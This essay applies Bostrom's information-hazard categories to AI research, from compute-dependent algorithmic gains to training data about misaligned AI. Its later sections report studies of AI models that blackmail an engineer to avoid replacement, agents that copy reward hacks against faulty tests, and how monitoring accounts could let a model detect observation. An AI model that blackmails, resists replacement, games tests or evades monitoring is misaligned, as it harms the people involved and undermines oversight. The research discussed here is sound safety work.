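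A model's error usually falls with compute along a power law. Leave aside the part of the error that no amount of training removes, and write the rest as a·C^(−α), where a larger α means faster improvement. Setting the errors of the old and new methods equal gives

f(C) = k · C^(1 − α_old/α_new),

where k is a constant. If a technique lowers the error without changing α, the gain is the same at every scale. If it raises α, the gain grows with compute. For example, if α_old is three-quarters of α_new, the gain grows with the fourth root of compute, so a developer with 10,000 times the compute gets ten times the gain.

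To find out which techniques behave this way, Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. They changed individual components of the transformer and measured how much more or less compute it needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Undoing four of the main improvements since 2017 at once barely changed α.

The efficiency gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers grows with scale. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling, which also helps more at large scale, adds a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total reconstructed gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. That total is about 3,360-fold at the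 2023 budget but may be only about 20-fold for someone using 10¹⁶ operations. A developer with more compute therefore gains far more from the same published ideas.

The larger figures are extrapolations from very small models, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied the difference in α by 25% either way. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had fitted curves to results from past models and found such effects negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats as settled that progress has mostly favoured large scales. That seems too confident because the finding rests on two innovations, but the direction is plausible.

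A researcher with eight chips may be able to invent an important technique without being able to tell that it is important, because its advantage may be small or even negative until someone tries it in a large model. Even if the technique has been public for years, a large company that reports using it successfully reveals that it works at scale, which others could not afford to test. That report can be a more valuable disclosure than the technique's original publication.

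Companies can keep such results to themselves. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) acknowledges that this could make developers with small budgets catch up considerably more slowly. In its model, they still catch up eventually if the industry continues to share some progress.

### When the idea is also the data

One technique in Llama 3 amounts to changing a number. The model represents word order by rotating lists of numbers through angles that depend on each word's position, and a setting called the base frequency controls how quickly those angles change. Meta's researchers found that models handled long texts better with a higher base frequency, and raised it from 10,000 to 500,000. Barnett estimates that their experiments took about 10²² operations.

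"Set the base frequency to 500,000" is specific data that an engineer can use without further design work. "Raise the base frequency" is a general idea. If Meta had published the idea without the number, a competent reader would have tried 100,000, then perhaps 500,000 and a million. If each trial took a day on eight chips, removing the number would have delayed that reader by about three days.

Removing the data works much better for a pathogen's genome. A stretch of just 100 genetic letters has 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁶⁰, and knowing that a dangerous one exists does little to narrow them down. Withholding GPT-2's weights also worked for a while, because someone who had read the paper still needed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of compute to recreate them. In both cases, the details are hard to recover from the idea. The usefulness of a redaction therefore depends on how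 much work it leaves for the readers who cause concern, including acquiring any unwritten know-how they lack, and not on whether the removed passage counts as data or as an idea.

If the half-price training method is a single line of code, the team cannot explain the principle without revealing the details. It could instead withhold measurements, such as how much compute the method saved and how large a model it was tested on. Readers would then have to run those tests themselves, which could be expensive for a large model. But without the measurements, the paper would give other scientists no reason to believe the method works.

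## Attention, imitation and what publishing reveals about the sender

Bostrom's four other transfer modes are attention, template, signaling and evocation. Through them, a publication can do harm even if it gives readers no new blueprint or principle. Bostrom thought people were especially likely to overlook these modes.

### Attention hazards

An attention hazard is a risk that comes from drawing attention to potent ideas or data, even when they are already public. In Bostrom's example, if a country talks mainly about protecting itself against viruses, an enemy may conclude that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals.

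He argues that there are too many ways to do harm for an adversary to try them all. Suppose 200 methods are described somewhere in public, and only one would suit the adversary's purpose. Trying them in random order would take about 100 attempts on average. A published list of ten that includes the right method cuts this to between five and six. Even a list with only a 50% chance of including it cuts the average to about 56, because a list without the right method wastes at most ten attempts.

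Data and idea hazards give an adversary new information, whereas with an attention hazard he could have found everything in a library. The boundary is not sharp, since pointing out the best of 200 public options also tells him something new. But the category is useful for answering the common excuse that repeating public information can't do any harm.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* quotes an April 1999 message from Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of al-Qaeda's leaders. He wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying aloud about how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme began the next month. He may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread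 over Washington, would kill half the population.

The case has limits. Former CIA director George Tenet traced al-Qaeda's interest to a Japanese cult's 1995 nerve gas attack in Tokyo. Attention also did not give al-Qaeda the ability to make a weapon. The group started with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, its first scientist failed to obtain a dangerous strain, and it had to abandon its laboratory after the US-led intervention in 2001.

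### A ranking of dangerous uses

If an institute ranked the 20 most dangerous uses of AI, drawing only on published papers, the ranking itself would be the most useful part for a malicious reader, though how useful would depend on what he already knew. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). That warning is very unlikely to have given hackers the idea of cyberattacks. Putting an obscure method at the top of a list would be riskier.

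A ranking from a respected institute could also help a malicious reader persuade other people. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) gives the example of a scammer who sees that cloned voices would be useful but has to convince a superior that they are worth the cost.

The reply is that defenders need the same ranking, because they have to divide a limited budget among all the methods an attacker might use, and the attacker needs only one that works. Ovadya and Whittlestone acknowledge the conflict. Researchers can reduce the attention hazard by being careful about what they tell the press, but it may take public concern to make telephone companies stop callers from faking their numbers.

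The institute could publish broad categories and send the ranking privately to people who can act on it. This works best when there are few defenders and the institute knows who they are. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic at first let only selected organisations use it, in a scheme called Project Glasswing. Analysts quoted in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* pointed out that Chinese companies rely on much of the same open-source software but would not get the same information about flaws in it.

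A publication that withholds details may still show which topics the sender considers important. *Hashmarks* (2023) proposes tests of dangerous knowledge in which the questions are public but cryptography conceals the answers. It acknowledges that the questions alone could point readers towards dangerous topics.

### When suppression draws interest

Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a book he calls "rather dull" that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

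There is some evidence that book bans work partly as advertising. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) compared banned books with similar books that were not banned. After high-profile bans, library loans of the banned books rose by 12% relative to the others. Loans also rose in states without bans. Lesser-known authors accounted for the increase, as one would expect if the bans made readers aware of their books.

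Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, examined China's sudden block of Instagram in 2014. They argue that people used to having some information will learn to evade a new block, and can then also reach material the government blocked long before.

Both studies concern visible restrictions on material that was already in circulation. A training technique that has never left a company is much harder to obtain, however curious people become. If a researcher quietly leaves a paragraph out of a draft, people have no restriction to notice. The warning therefore applies mainly to public refusals and to attempts to withdraw something after its release.

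Anthropic publicly refused to release its Mythos model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement. They belonged to a chat group that looks for information about unreleased AI models, according to Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026). The secrecy may have attracted them, but the group had reportedly also accessed other unreleased Anthropic models, so it probably did not need the publicity about this one.

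### Template hazards

Some useful information never takes the form of a statement. Bostrom mentions the processes and organisational structures that give one firm an advantage and that a competitor might imitate. People also shape their personalities by emulating others, sometimes without noticing, so a bad role model is a template hazard too. (AI models may also pick up bad behaviour from published examples, a worry raised in *Consider keeping your threat models private*.)

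People can copy a template in Bostrom's sense without being able to say what they have copied. He does not mean a form to fill in or a sample of code. The category adds nothing if a written description would be just as useful to the imitator, because "data" or "idea" already covers that case.

A laboratory's team structure can be a template. Suppose the team with the half-price training method works well because its engineers and theorists share an office and anyone can stop a doubtful experiment. A written description of those habits would convey an idea. But the team may not know which of its habits matter, so a rival might do better to copy the whole arrangement. "Template" is a useful category because visitors and former employees have seen the arrangement, and leaving a paragraph out of a paper does not hide it.

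It adds much less for an open agent framework, which is software that lets a model carry out tasks by running commands and editing files. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked more than 500,000 lines of code from its coding agent, Claude Code. A Chinese article translated by ChinaTalk cites a security researcher's view that the leak would help adversaries catch up sooner. The code is data, and the design principles a reader can extract from it are ideas. "Template" would add something only if developers copied a careless default without thinking, such as letting an agent run commands without asking permission.

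A research workflow falls somewhere between these cases. Suppose AI agents run small experiments overnight, and each morning researchers choose which to pursue. The outline of this workflow is an idea and its scripts are data, but neither includes the researchers' sense of which results deserve a second look, which newcomers learn mostly by watching.

Others can also copy a safety measure and use it differently. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a fictional Chinese version of Project Glasswing. Government ministries and major state-owned firms get a powerful model first and repair their own systems, while the security ministry uses it to look for ways to break into foreign ones. A real government would not need Anthropic's code or data to copy the arrangement.

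### Signaling hazards

A signaling hazard arises when someone's words or actions reveal a hidden quality of that person or organisation. For example, people may give to the poor partly to appear generous, so their gifts also reveal something about them. Bostrom treats the risk of signaling to rivals that something can be done as an idea hazard instead.

His example of the danger is a topic that attracts cranks. Serious academics may avoid it because working on it could make them look flaky, and those who work on it anyway may be unfairly discredited. Society may also lose if the ablest researchers stay away, or if they protect themselves by using less effective methods that cranks find hard to imitate, such as elaborate mathematics and expensive equipment. Removing sensitive details from a paper does not help, since the topic alone creates the risk.

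The early reputation of AI risk research seems to fit. One researcher told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". *Diary of a Doomer* is a memoir by someone who began a master's degree in deep learning in Montreal in 2013. The writer expected experts to have good reasons not to worry about human extinction, but found that most had not really thought about it. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* argues that the field adopted the label "AI safety" around 2015 partly to gain legitimacy by including ordinary problems such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing.

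This does not prove that fear for their reputations kept able people away. Some may never have considered the subject, or may have thought the arguments were wrong, and nobody can count the researchers who were interested but chose safer work. The stigma has weakened in any case, and by 2023 *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) could present the field's history as the growth of an academic subject.

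### Revealing a lead

When a company announces record test results, its rivals learn that such results are possible, which is an idea hazard. They also learn how far ahead the company is, which is a signaling hazard because its lead is a hidden quality of the sender.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that announcements like this push competitors to respond with quick releases, often cutting short their planned safety evaluations. ChinaTalk reports that in June 2026, two months after the Mythos announcement, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai said publicly that China would have a comparable model before the end of the year. The announcement gave him a specific model to name as a target, though his company may have been working toward one like it anyway.

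Revealing a lead can also calm a race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* models developers who can sacrifice safety for speed. They compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but sacrifice more safety if they discover that they are close. Public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning, but it makes people better off when a small lead matters less.

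Staying silent has its own risks. Rivals may act on rumours of a breakthrough, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that have agreed to slow down. In its model, the longer a company's progress stays hidden, the bigger the lead it can build before a rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a period of rapid AI progress that takes three racing laboratories 18 months. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the same progress would take 69 months, as it would under a coordinated agreement. The laboratories would have to share the findings behind a lead, not just reveal that the lead exists. The numbers are illustrative, but the model shows why publishing capability findings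 need not speed up a race.

### What a refusal reveals

Refusing to publish can also be a signal. One Chinese commentator translated by ChinaTalk observed that Anthropic would not let people use its strongest model but was "telling you exactly how strong that model is". Bostrom discusses inferences from secrecy under attention hazards, but they also fit his definition of signaling because they are about what the sender has.

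How much a refusal to publish reveals depends on what else the sender withholds. Suppose a laboratory produces 100 results a year, of which five are valuable. If it withholds only those five, anyone who hears of a withheld result knows that it is valuable. If it also withholds 20 ordinary results, the chance that a withheld result is valuable falls to 5 in 25, or 20%, but other researchers go without 20 harmless results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's policy of withholding results by default also makes each refusal less revealing, whether or not that was its purpose.

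Outsiders must also believe that the refusal is sincere. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing".

### Evocation hazards

An evocation hazard is a risk that the way someone presents information will trigger undesirable mental states. Bostrom's example is a vivid description of an event, which can set off psychological processes that dry prose would not. An author can address this hazard by changing the wording while keeping every fact, whereas the danger in data and idea hazards lies in the content, which the author can remove.

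Cohen could have given his estimate of deaths in a written report, but few people would have remembered it. He illustrated it with a bag of sugar instead, and a photograph of him holding the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

In an interview with a Chinese technology outlet, translated by ChinaTalk, an anonymous security researcher described one AI risk in both dry and vivid terms. The dry version was that Mythos lowers the barrier to entry for cyberattacks. The vivid version was that a serious attack used to take experts months in a dark room, but soon a village idler might only have to shout a few voice messages at an AI while picking at his feet.

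The two accounts make nearly the same claim. The vivid one is easier to remember and might persuade a company to repair its systems. It might also make an amateur think he could carry out an attack, or frighten other readers more than the facts justify. The researcher also joked that half the people in internet security should jump into a river, then had to explain that this was hyperbole.

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus describes the public reaction to the model as panic and notes that the world had not ended two months later, when Anthropic added safeguards and released it more widely. The reaction can't show how much the wording mattered, because people were also responding to the claims themselves. Testing that would require giving two groups of readers the same facts in different prose. Vivid writing can also do good. ChinaTalk wrote its scenarios as fiction because it hoped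 to encourage flexible thinking about how to prepare.

### The six modes applied to AI results

The table rates how well each mode fits four kinds of AI result. An attack method is a procedure for making an AI system do something its developer tried to prevent. A capability finding shows what a system can do, not how to build it. The ratings are judgements about typical cases.

| Mode | Training technique | Architecture | Attack method | Capability finding |
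|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Strong: exact settings save readers many trials | Strong: developers can build from a full specification | Strong: an attacker can reuse the exact text or code | Weak: test scores do not explain how to build the system |
| Idea | Strong: a one-line principle may be enough | Strong: a general design guides a prepared developer | Strong: the principle helps attackers invent variants | Strong: rivals learn that the ability is achievable |
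| Attention | Strong: praise from a large company picks one technique out of many | Weak: developers already watch the few leading designs | Strong: publicity points attackers to one weakness among many | Strong: a ranking shows which misuses are worth trying |
| Template | Weak: rivals may copy the team's habits, but words can convey the technique | No fit: a design is explicit, so "data" and "idea" cover it | Weak: others may imitate a publicised attacker's conduct | No fit: a result alone offers no way of working to imitate |
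| Signaling | Weak: it shows skill but not how good the company's best model is | Weak: a new design reveals ability but rarely the size of a lead | Weak: publishing may make the researcher look reckless | Strong: it can reveal how far ahead a laboratory is |
| Evocation | No fit: livelier prose does not make the method more dangerous | No fit: readers use the design, whatever the style | Weak: a dramatic demonstration may tempt amateurs | Strong: a vivid account can cause panic or overconfidence |

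## Harm to the one who knows, whether a person or an AI model

A hazard to the knower, unlike an exfohazard, harms the one who learns or holds the information. Bostrom lists such cases under several headings because some require an adversary, while others require only that the reader respond emotionally.

### What knowledge can cost a person

A knowing-too-much hazard arises when having information makes someone a target. When Stalin's second wife apparently killed herself in 1932, officials attributed her death to appendicitis. Two doctors refused to sign the false certificate, and a court later sentenced them to death in an allegedly unrelated trial.

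In AI research, a rival that cannot break into the company's computers may try to bribe or threaten an engineer who knows the half-price training method by heart. Even an exfohazard can therefore endanger its holder once others know that he has it.

A commitment hazard is the risk that learning something makes it harder to commit credibly to a course of action. Bostrom points out that blackmail cannot work on a woman who doesn't know that anyone has incriminating information about her. Once she finds out, she has a reason to pay. Similarly, an engineer who never learned the password to the model weights cannot reveal it, and a criminal who understands this has little reason to threaten him.

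Information can also strengthen a bias. In one of Bostrom's examples, a person who already overestimates himself gets a good score on a trivia quiz and becomes more conceited. A researcher who knows which of two models is her own may likewise judge its answers too kindly, so careful researchers hide from the judges which model wrote each answer.

Spoilers matter in AI research too. Just as hide-and-seek is pointless if the seeker knows where everyone is, a test is much less useful if the people building a system have seen the questions, because they may tune the system to those questions without meaning to.

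Finally, information can harm people simply by distressing them. Bostrom imagines a dying mother whose son has just been killed in a distant war. If the letter with the news arrives late, she dies in peace. AI researchers can find their subject frightening, but much of that fear comes from a general view of where AI is heading, and leaving a paragraph out of a paper would not relieve it.

### Roko's basilisk

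In AI, the best-known idea said to harm those who know it is an argument that a user called Roko posted in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog founded by Yudkowsky. The argument was named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing it would supposedly put people in danger. Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* reconstructs the reasoning, which goes roughly as follows.

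1. Humanity may one day build a superintelligent AI that does what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.
2. Such an AI would want to have come into existence as soon as possible.
3. It might therefore adopt a policy of punishing people who knew about threats to humanity's survival but did not give all their spare income to reducing them.
4. Anyone today who works out that the AI would have this policy has a reason to pay now, so the policy can have an effect before the AI exists.
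5. The threat can only influence people who have thought about it, so they are the ones the AI would punish.

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this sort. Outsiders later misread the argument as support for Yudkowsky's plans for AI.

The idea that a policy can affect events before the AI exists relies on an unorthodox theory of rational choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Standard causal decision theory treats the other player's choice as fixed. Defecting then always pays more, since it earns $15 instead of $10 if the other player cooperates and $1 instead of nothing if the other player defects.

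But if the other player is an exact copy, both will make the same choice, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each. Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which takes this link into account, the player should cooperate. Roko applied the same reasoning to a person and a future AI, treating the person's mental model of the AI as the copy.

Most LessWrong users rejected the argument. The obvious objection is that once the AI exists, punishing people uses up resources and cannot change what they did. This objection relies on causal decision theory, so it does not refute the argument for someone who prefers Yudkowsky's decision theory. But Yudkowsky himself objected in 2014 that the AI would do best if people believed the threat and it never carried it out. To rule that out, a person would need very detailed knowledge of how the AI reasons, and he said that nobody on Earth had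 it.

A person can also adopt a policy of never giving in to blackmail, which removes the reason to threaten her. Decision theorists have not fully formalised this defence, but nobody has shown that theories like Yudkowsky's recommend giving in, either.

In response to the post, Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the discussion and banned the subject for several years. Roko had mentioned that one person at Yudkowsky's institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky later said he had thought the argument was wrong but worried that someone might repair it, and that he saw no benefit in spreading it.

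The ban spread the argument instead, because it made the subject look forbidden and stopped LessWrong users from explaining on their own site why they disagreed. RationalWiki, an outside website, became the main source, and its editors inferred from the ban that LessWrong users believed the argument. By 2014 the story had reached the magazine *Slate* and the webcomic *xkcd*. Another article, also called *Roko's basilisk*, reports that Yudkowsky called the removal "a huge mistake".

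It is hard to generalise from one odd incident, and the only reported harm to a reader was distress. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, which an unsound argument is not. The case resembles that of Bob and the scripture, because an accurate report of the argument could upset only someone who wrongly believed it.

### When the reader is a machine

Bostrom uses the term "information system hazard" for the risk that some input will make a non-human information system behave worse. He was thinking mainly of viruses, worms and corrupted software. A language model is also such a system, because its behaviour depends on the text it processes, both in training and in use. The harmful input need not be true, since a computer virus is neither true nor false and a model can learn from fiction.

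If a model learns from stories to blackmail people, the victim is the person it blackmails, and nobody has to assume that the model suffers. The case is still classified the same way, because Bostrom explicitly counts harm to a system's users and to third parties. Similarly, he warns parents to keep their children away from delinquent friends, whose influence may also end up hurting the neighbours.

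The precautions depend on whether the one who knows is a person or a model. A person can decide for himself whether to risk a spoiler, but a model's developer chooses what the model reads, and the people who might suffer have no say. The developer therefore bears most of the responsibility, and whoever wrote the text bears less.

### Leaked test questions

The simplest problem occurs when the answers to a benchmark, or standard test, get into the training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on a 100-question test, and the answers to 30 typical questions have leaked. If it remembers all 30 answers and solves 60% of the other 70 questions, it scores 72%. Anyone who uses the score to choose a model, or to decide whether one is safe, will overestimate its ability by 12 points.

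Tests of a model's behavior have the same weakness. In 2025 Anthropic published a test in which a model plays an AI agent that is about to be replaced. It reads in company emails that the engineer responsible for replacing it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Newer models may have read about this test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues therefore ran most of the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose initial training took place before Anthropic published the test.

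The same study shows that a good test score is weak evidence of good behaviour when a model has practised on similar cases. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on thousands of dilemmas that resembled the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike those dilemmas, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Deliberate training of this kind and an accidental leak can both make a model look safer than it is.

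### Does text about misbehaving AI cause misbehaviour?

A more worrying possibility is that models learn how an AI is supposed to act from what people write about AI. TurnTrout raised this concern in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (March 2025). Warnings about misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, might therefore help to cause it.

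Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One version used ordinary web text. For another, the team removed most text about AI, roughly 9% of the data. Two more versions used ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. AIs behaved badly in the documents for one version and well in those for the other.

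The team then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The artificial documents covered situations from 2,671 of these scenarios. The team held back the other 1,503 to test whether the effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover.

| Training text | Misaligned choices on questions the documents covered | Misaligned choices on held-back questions |
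|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even on the held-back questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so a rate of 51% may just mean that the model had no preference. The extra bad examples also made no difference to the held-back questions. Removing text about AI did help with those, but the filter was broad, so we can't tell which of the removed text mattered.

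Developers normally follow this initial training with post-training, which teaches a model to behave as an assistant. After post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added good examples. The model trained with added bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

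OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports results from a larger model, similar to its o4-mini. OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 good documents from the same collection, another on 230,000 bad ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason, with no safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on good and bad documents mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the third. In tests where the models acted as agents, all three had similar average scores.

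One exception was a blackmail test, on which the model with good documents behaved better. This agrees with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who had more success with good examples. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail and many described difficult conversations. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

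Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations its safety training did not cover, a model falls back on expectations from its initial training. On their account, it treats the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as an AI in science fiction would. A related test supports this, since Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

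AI Futures Project makes the sceptical case in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, arguing that post-training influences a model much more than anything it reads beforehand. The group has a stake in the question because it publishes scenarios in which AI goes badly wrong. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which fake documents described Claude as a habitual reward hacker, one that gets good scores by exploiting flaws in how people grade its work. Claude became more likely to cheat after reading them, but even simple post-training on its behaviour removed most of the effect.

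Both views can be partly right. What a model has read about AI probably matters most in situations that post-training didn't cover, and there will be some because nobody can list every situation a model will meet. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training could still adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended conduct they had read first. So far, though, the experiments give much better evidence that good examples help than that ordinary writing about bad behaviour does lasting harm.

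### What agents copy while they work

Something a model reads during a task can change its behaviour without changing its weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests. Agents could stay honest by handing in a correct program and accepting the failed test, or by pointing out that the test was wrong.

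When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The cheat may have spread because the record showed agents a method that worked, or because the word "accepted" suggested that cheating was allowed. There is evidence for both. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that then saw one still cheated, so approval was not necessary. But approval did increase cheating. In another experiment, agents saw no cheat, but some read a sentence explaining that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. Of the 68 agents that read it, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 that did not. The sentence was true, so it was an information hazard even in Bostrom's strict sense.

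The effect partly outlasted the task. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect did not carry over to the new agent.

These results do not apply to all models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Still, the results show that testing a model alone can miss how it behaves once it sees other agents' work.

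### Publishing for human readers only

None of this is a strong reason for researchers to stop writing about misaligned AI. A paper of 10,000 tokens would make up one part in 50 million of the 500 billion tokens in the main stage of Tice and colleagues' training. They added 5 billion tokens of bad examples to that stage, the equivalent of 500,000 such papers, and the effect was modest. AI Futures Project makes a similar point about its own scenarios and adds that developers should clean their data if the problem proves serious. A paper that describes one named model might matter more than its length suggests, because a later model could identify with that model.

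Authors can mark their documents to make them easier to remove from training data. The usual mark is a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. Developers can search for the string and delete every document that contains it. If a finished model can complete the string from its first few characters, its training data probably included some marked text.

Marking works best when the danger lies in a specific fact, such as the answer to a test question. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's chain of thought, which could help the model work out when someone is watching. Because people can still read a marked paper, marking hinders safety researchers much less than withholding the paper would, but it doesn't help with the half-price training method, where the concern is human readers.

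The practice depends on developers' cooperation, and a developer that ignores the string loses nothing immediately. The string is also lost when someone quotes, translates or summarises the document without copying the string itself. It also creates an attention hazard, because anyone who searches the web for it gets a list of documents that their authors considered sensitive.

Developers can also filter unmarked text, with mixed results. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a program that predicts which training examples will cause misalignment. Removing those examples often reduced misalignment, as measured by a multiple-choice test. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) used records of agents' behaviour generated by a model instructed to misbehave. Removing the harmful actions did not remove the misalignment, apparently because the rest of the data still contained traces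 of it. This finding may not apply to papers by human authors.

Filtering can also remove helpful text. Many of the documents that helped most in Tice and colleagues' experiments described an AI that considered misbehaving and decided against it. A filter that deleted every mention of misbehaviour would delete those documents.

A canary string in training data also does not affect what agents read while they work. An agent that searches the web can open a marked paper like any other, unless its software checks for the string. Vaid's agents found the cheat in a file in their working directory, and an early warning helped. When the record did not label the cheat, 20% of agents cheated after an honest teammate warned them about it in the team chat, but 82% did so when the record marked it as accepted. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it has passed hidden tests, and that warnings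 reach the team before then.

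## Misuse and acceleration: two different reasons to withhold a finding

A research team might withhold a finding because of a misuse hazard, the risk that someone such as a criminal will use it to hurt people. The team might also withhold it because of an acceleration hazard, the risk that it will speed up AI progress in general so much that safety work can't keep up. This can happen when legitimate laboratories use the finding to build stronger models. OpenAI gave misuse as its reason for holding back GPT-2, while Conjecture wrote its secrecy policy with acceleration in mind.

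### Enemies, competitors and progress in general

Three of Bostrom's categories cover misuse and acceleration, though neither term is his. An enemy hazard arises when a current or potential enemy obtains information that makes him stronger and so more of a threat. A competitiveness hazard arises when information strengthens a competitor, even one who means no harm. Bostrom's example is losing a job to an applicant who knew more. A development hazard arises from progress in a field as a whole.

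Bostrom's test for a development hazard is that the harm does not depend on any particular existing rivalry. A technology is a development hazard if it would probably cause a severe accident, or if all sorts of people, groups and states could abuse it. If the trouble is that it would strengthen a certain enemy more than us, it is an enemy hazard. Bostrom admits that the line between the two is somewhat vague.

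Misuse can be either an enemy hazard or a development hazard. Suppose someone discovers how to make a bank's chatbot reveal customers' details. If only one hostile intelligence agency has the skill to exploit this, the finding is an enemy hazard. If any petty thief could exploit it, it is a development hazard, because the danger would remain even if that agency closed.

The half-price training method can also be either a competitiveness hazard or a development hazard. Its inventors may worry that their closest rival will catch up, which is a competitiveness hazard and mostly their own problem. Or they may worry that the whole industry will reach dangerous models before anyone can control them. That worry would remain if new companies replaced all of today's, so it is a development hazard. Only this second worry concerns acceleration, though it does assume some competition, because a developer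 with no rivals could take its time.

### Climbing the technology tree

Bostrom argues that the leader in a technology race can make itself worse off by innovating faster. He imagines a country so far ahead in military technology that it has little to fear. More research could extend its lead a little, but secrets may leak faster as the gap widens, and it may be impossible to stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead. In that case, inventing new generations faster does not lengthen the lead. The country and its rivals develop more advanced weapons sooner, which may make wars more destructive.

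Suppose the enemy always acquires each generation of weapons just as the leader introduces the next. If the leader introduces a new generation every four years (an invented figure), it is four years ahead and reaches the fifth new generation after 20 years. If it works twice as fast, it reaches the fifth generation after ten years but is only two years ahead.

There may also be a limit to how far a technology can advance, and Bostrom suggests that the hydrogen bomb may be close to that limit for weapons meant to deter. Once every country reaches the limit, the leader loses its lead, so a country that wants to stay ahead for as long as possible should advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. He also describes the opposite strategy, in which the leader accepts that its discoveries will leak and stays a few steps ahead by making new ones.

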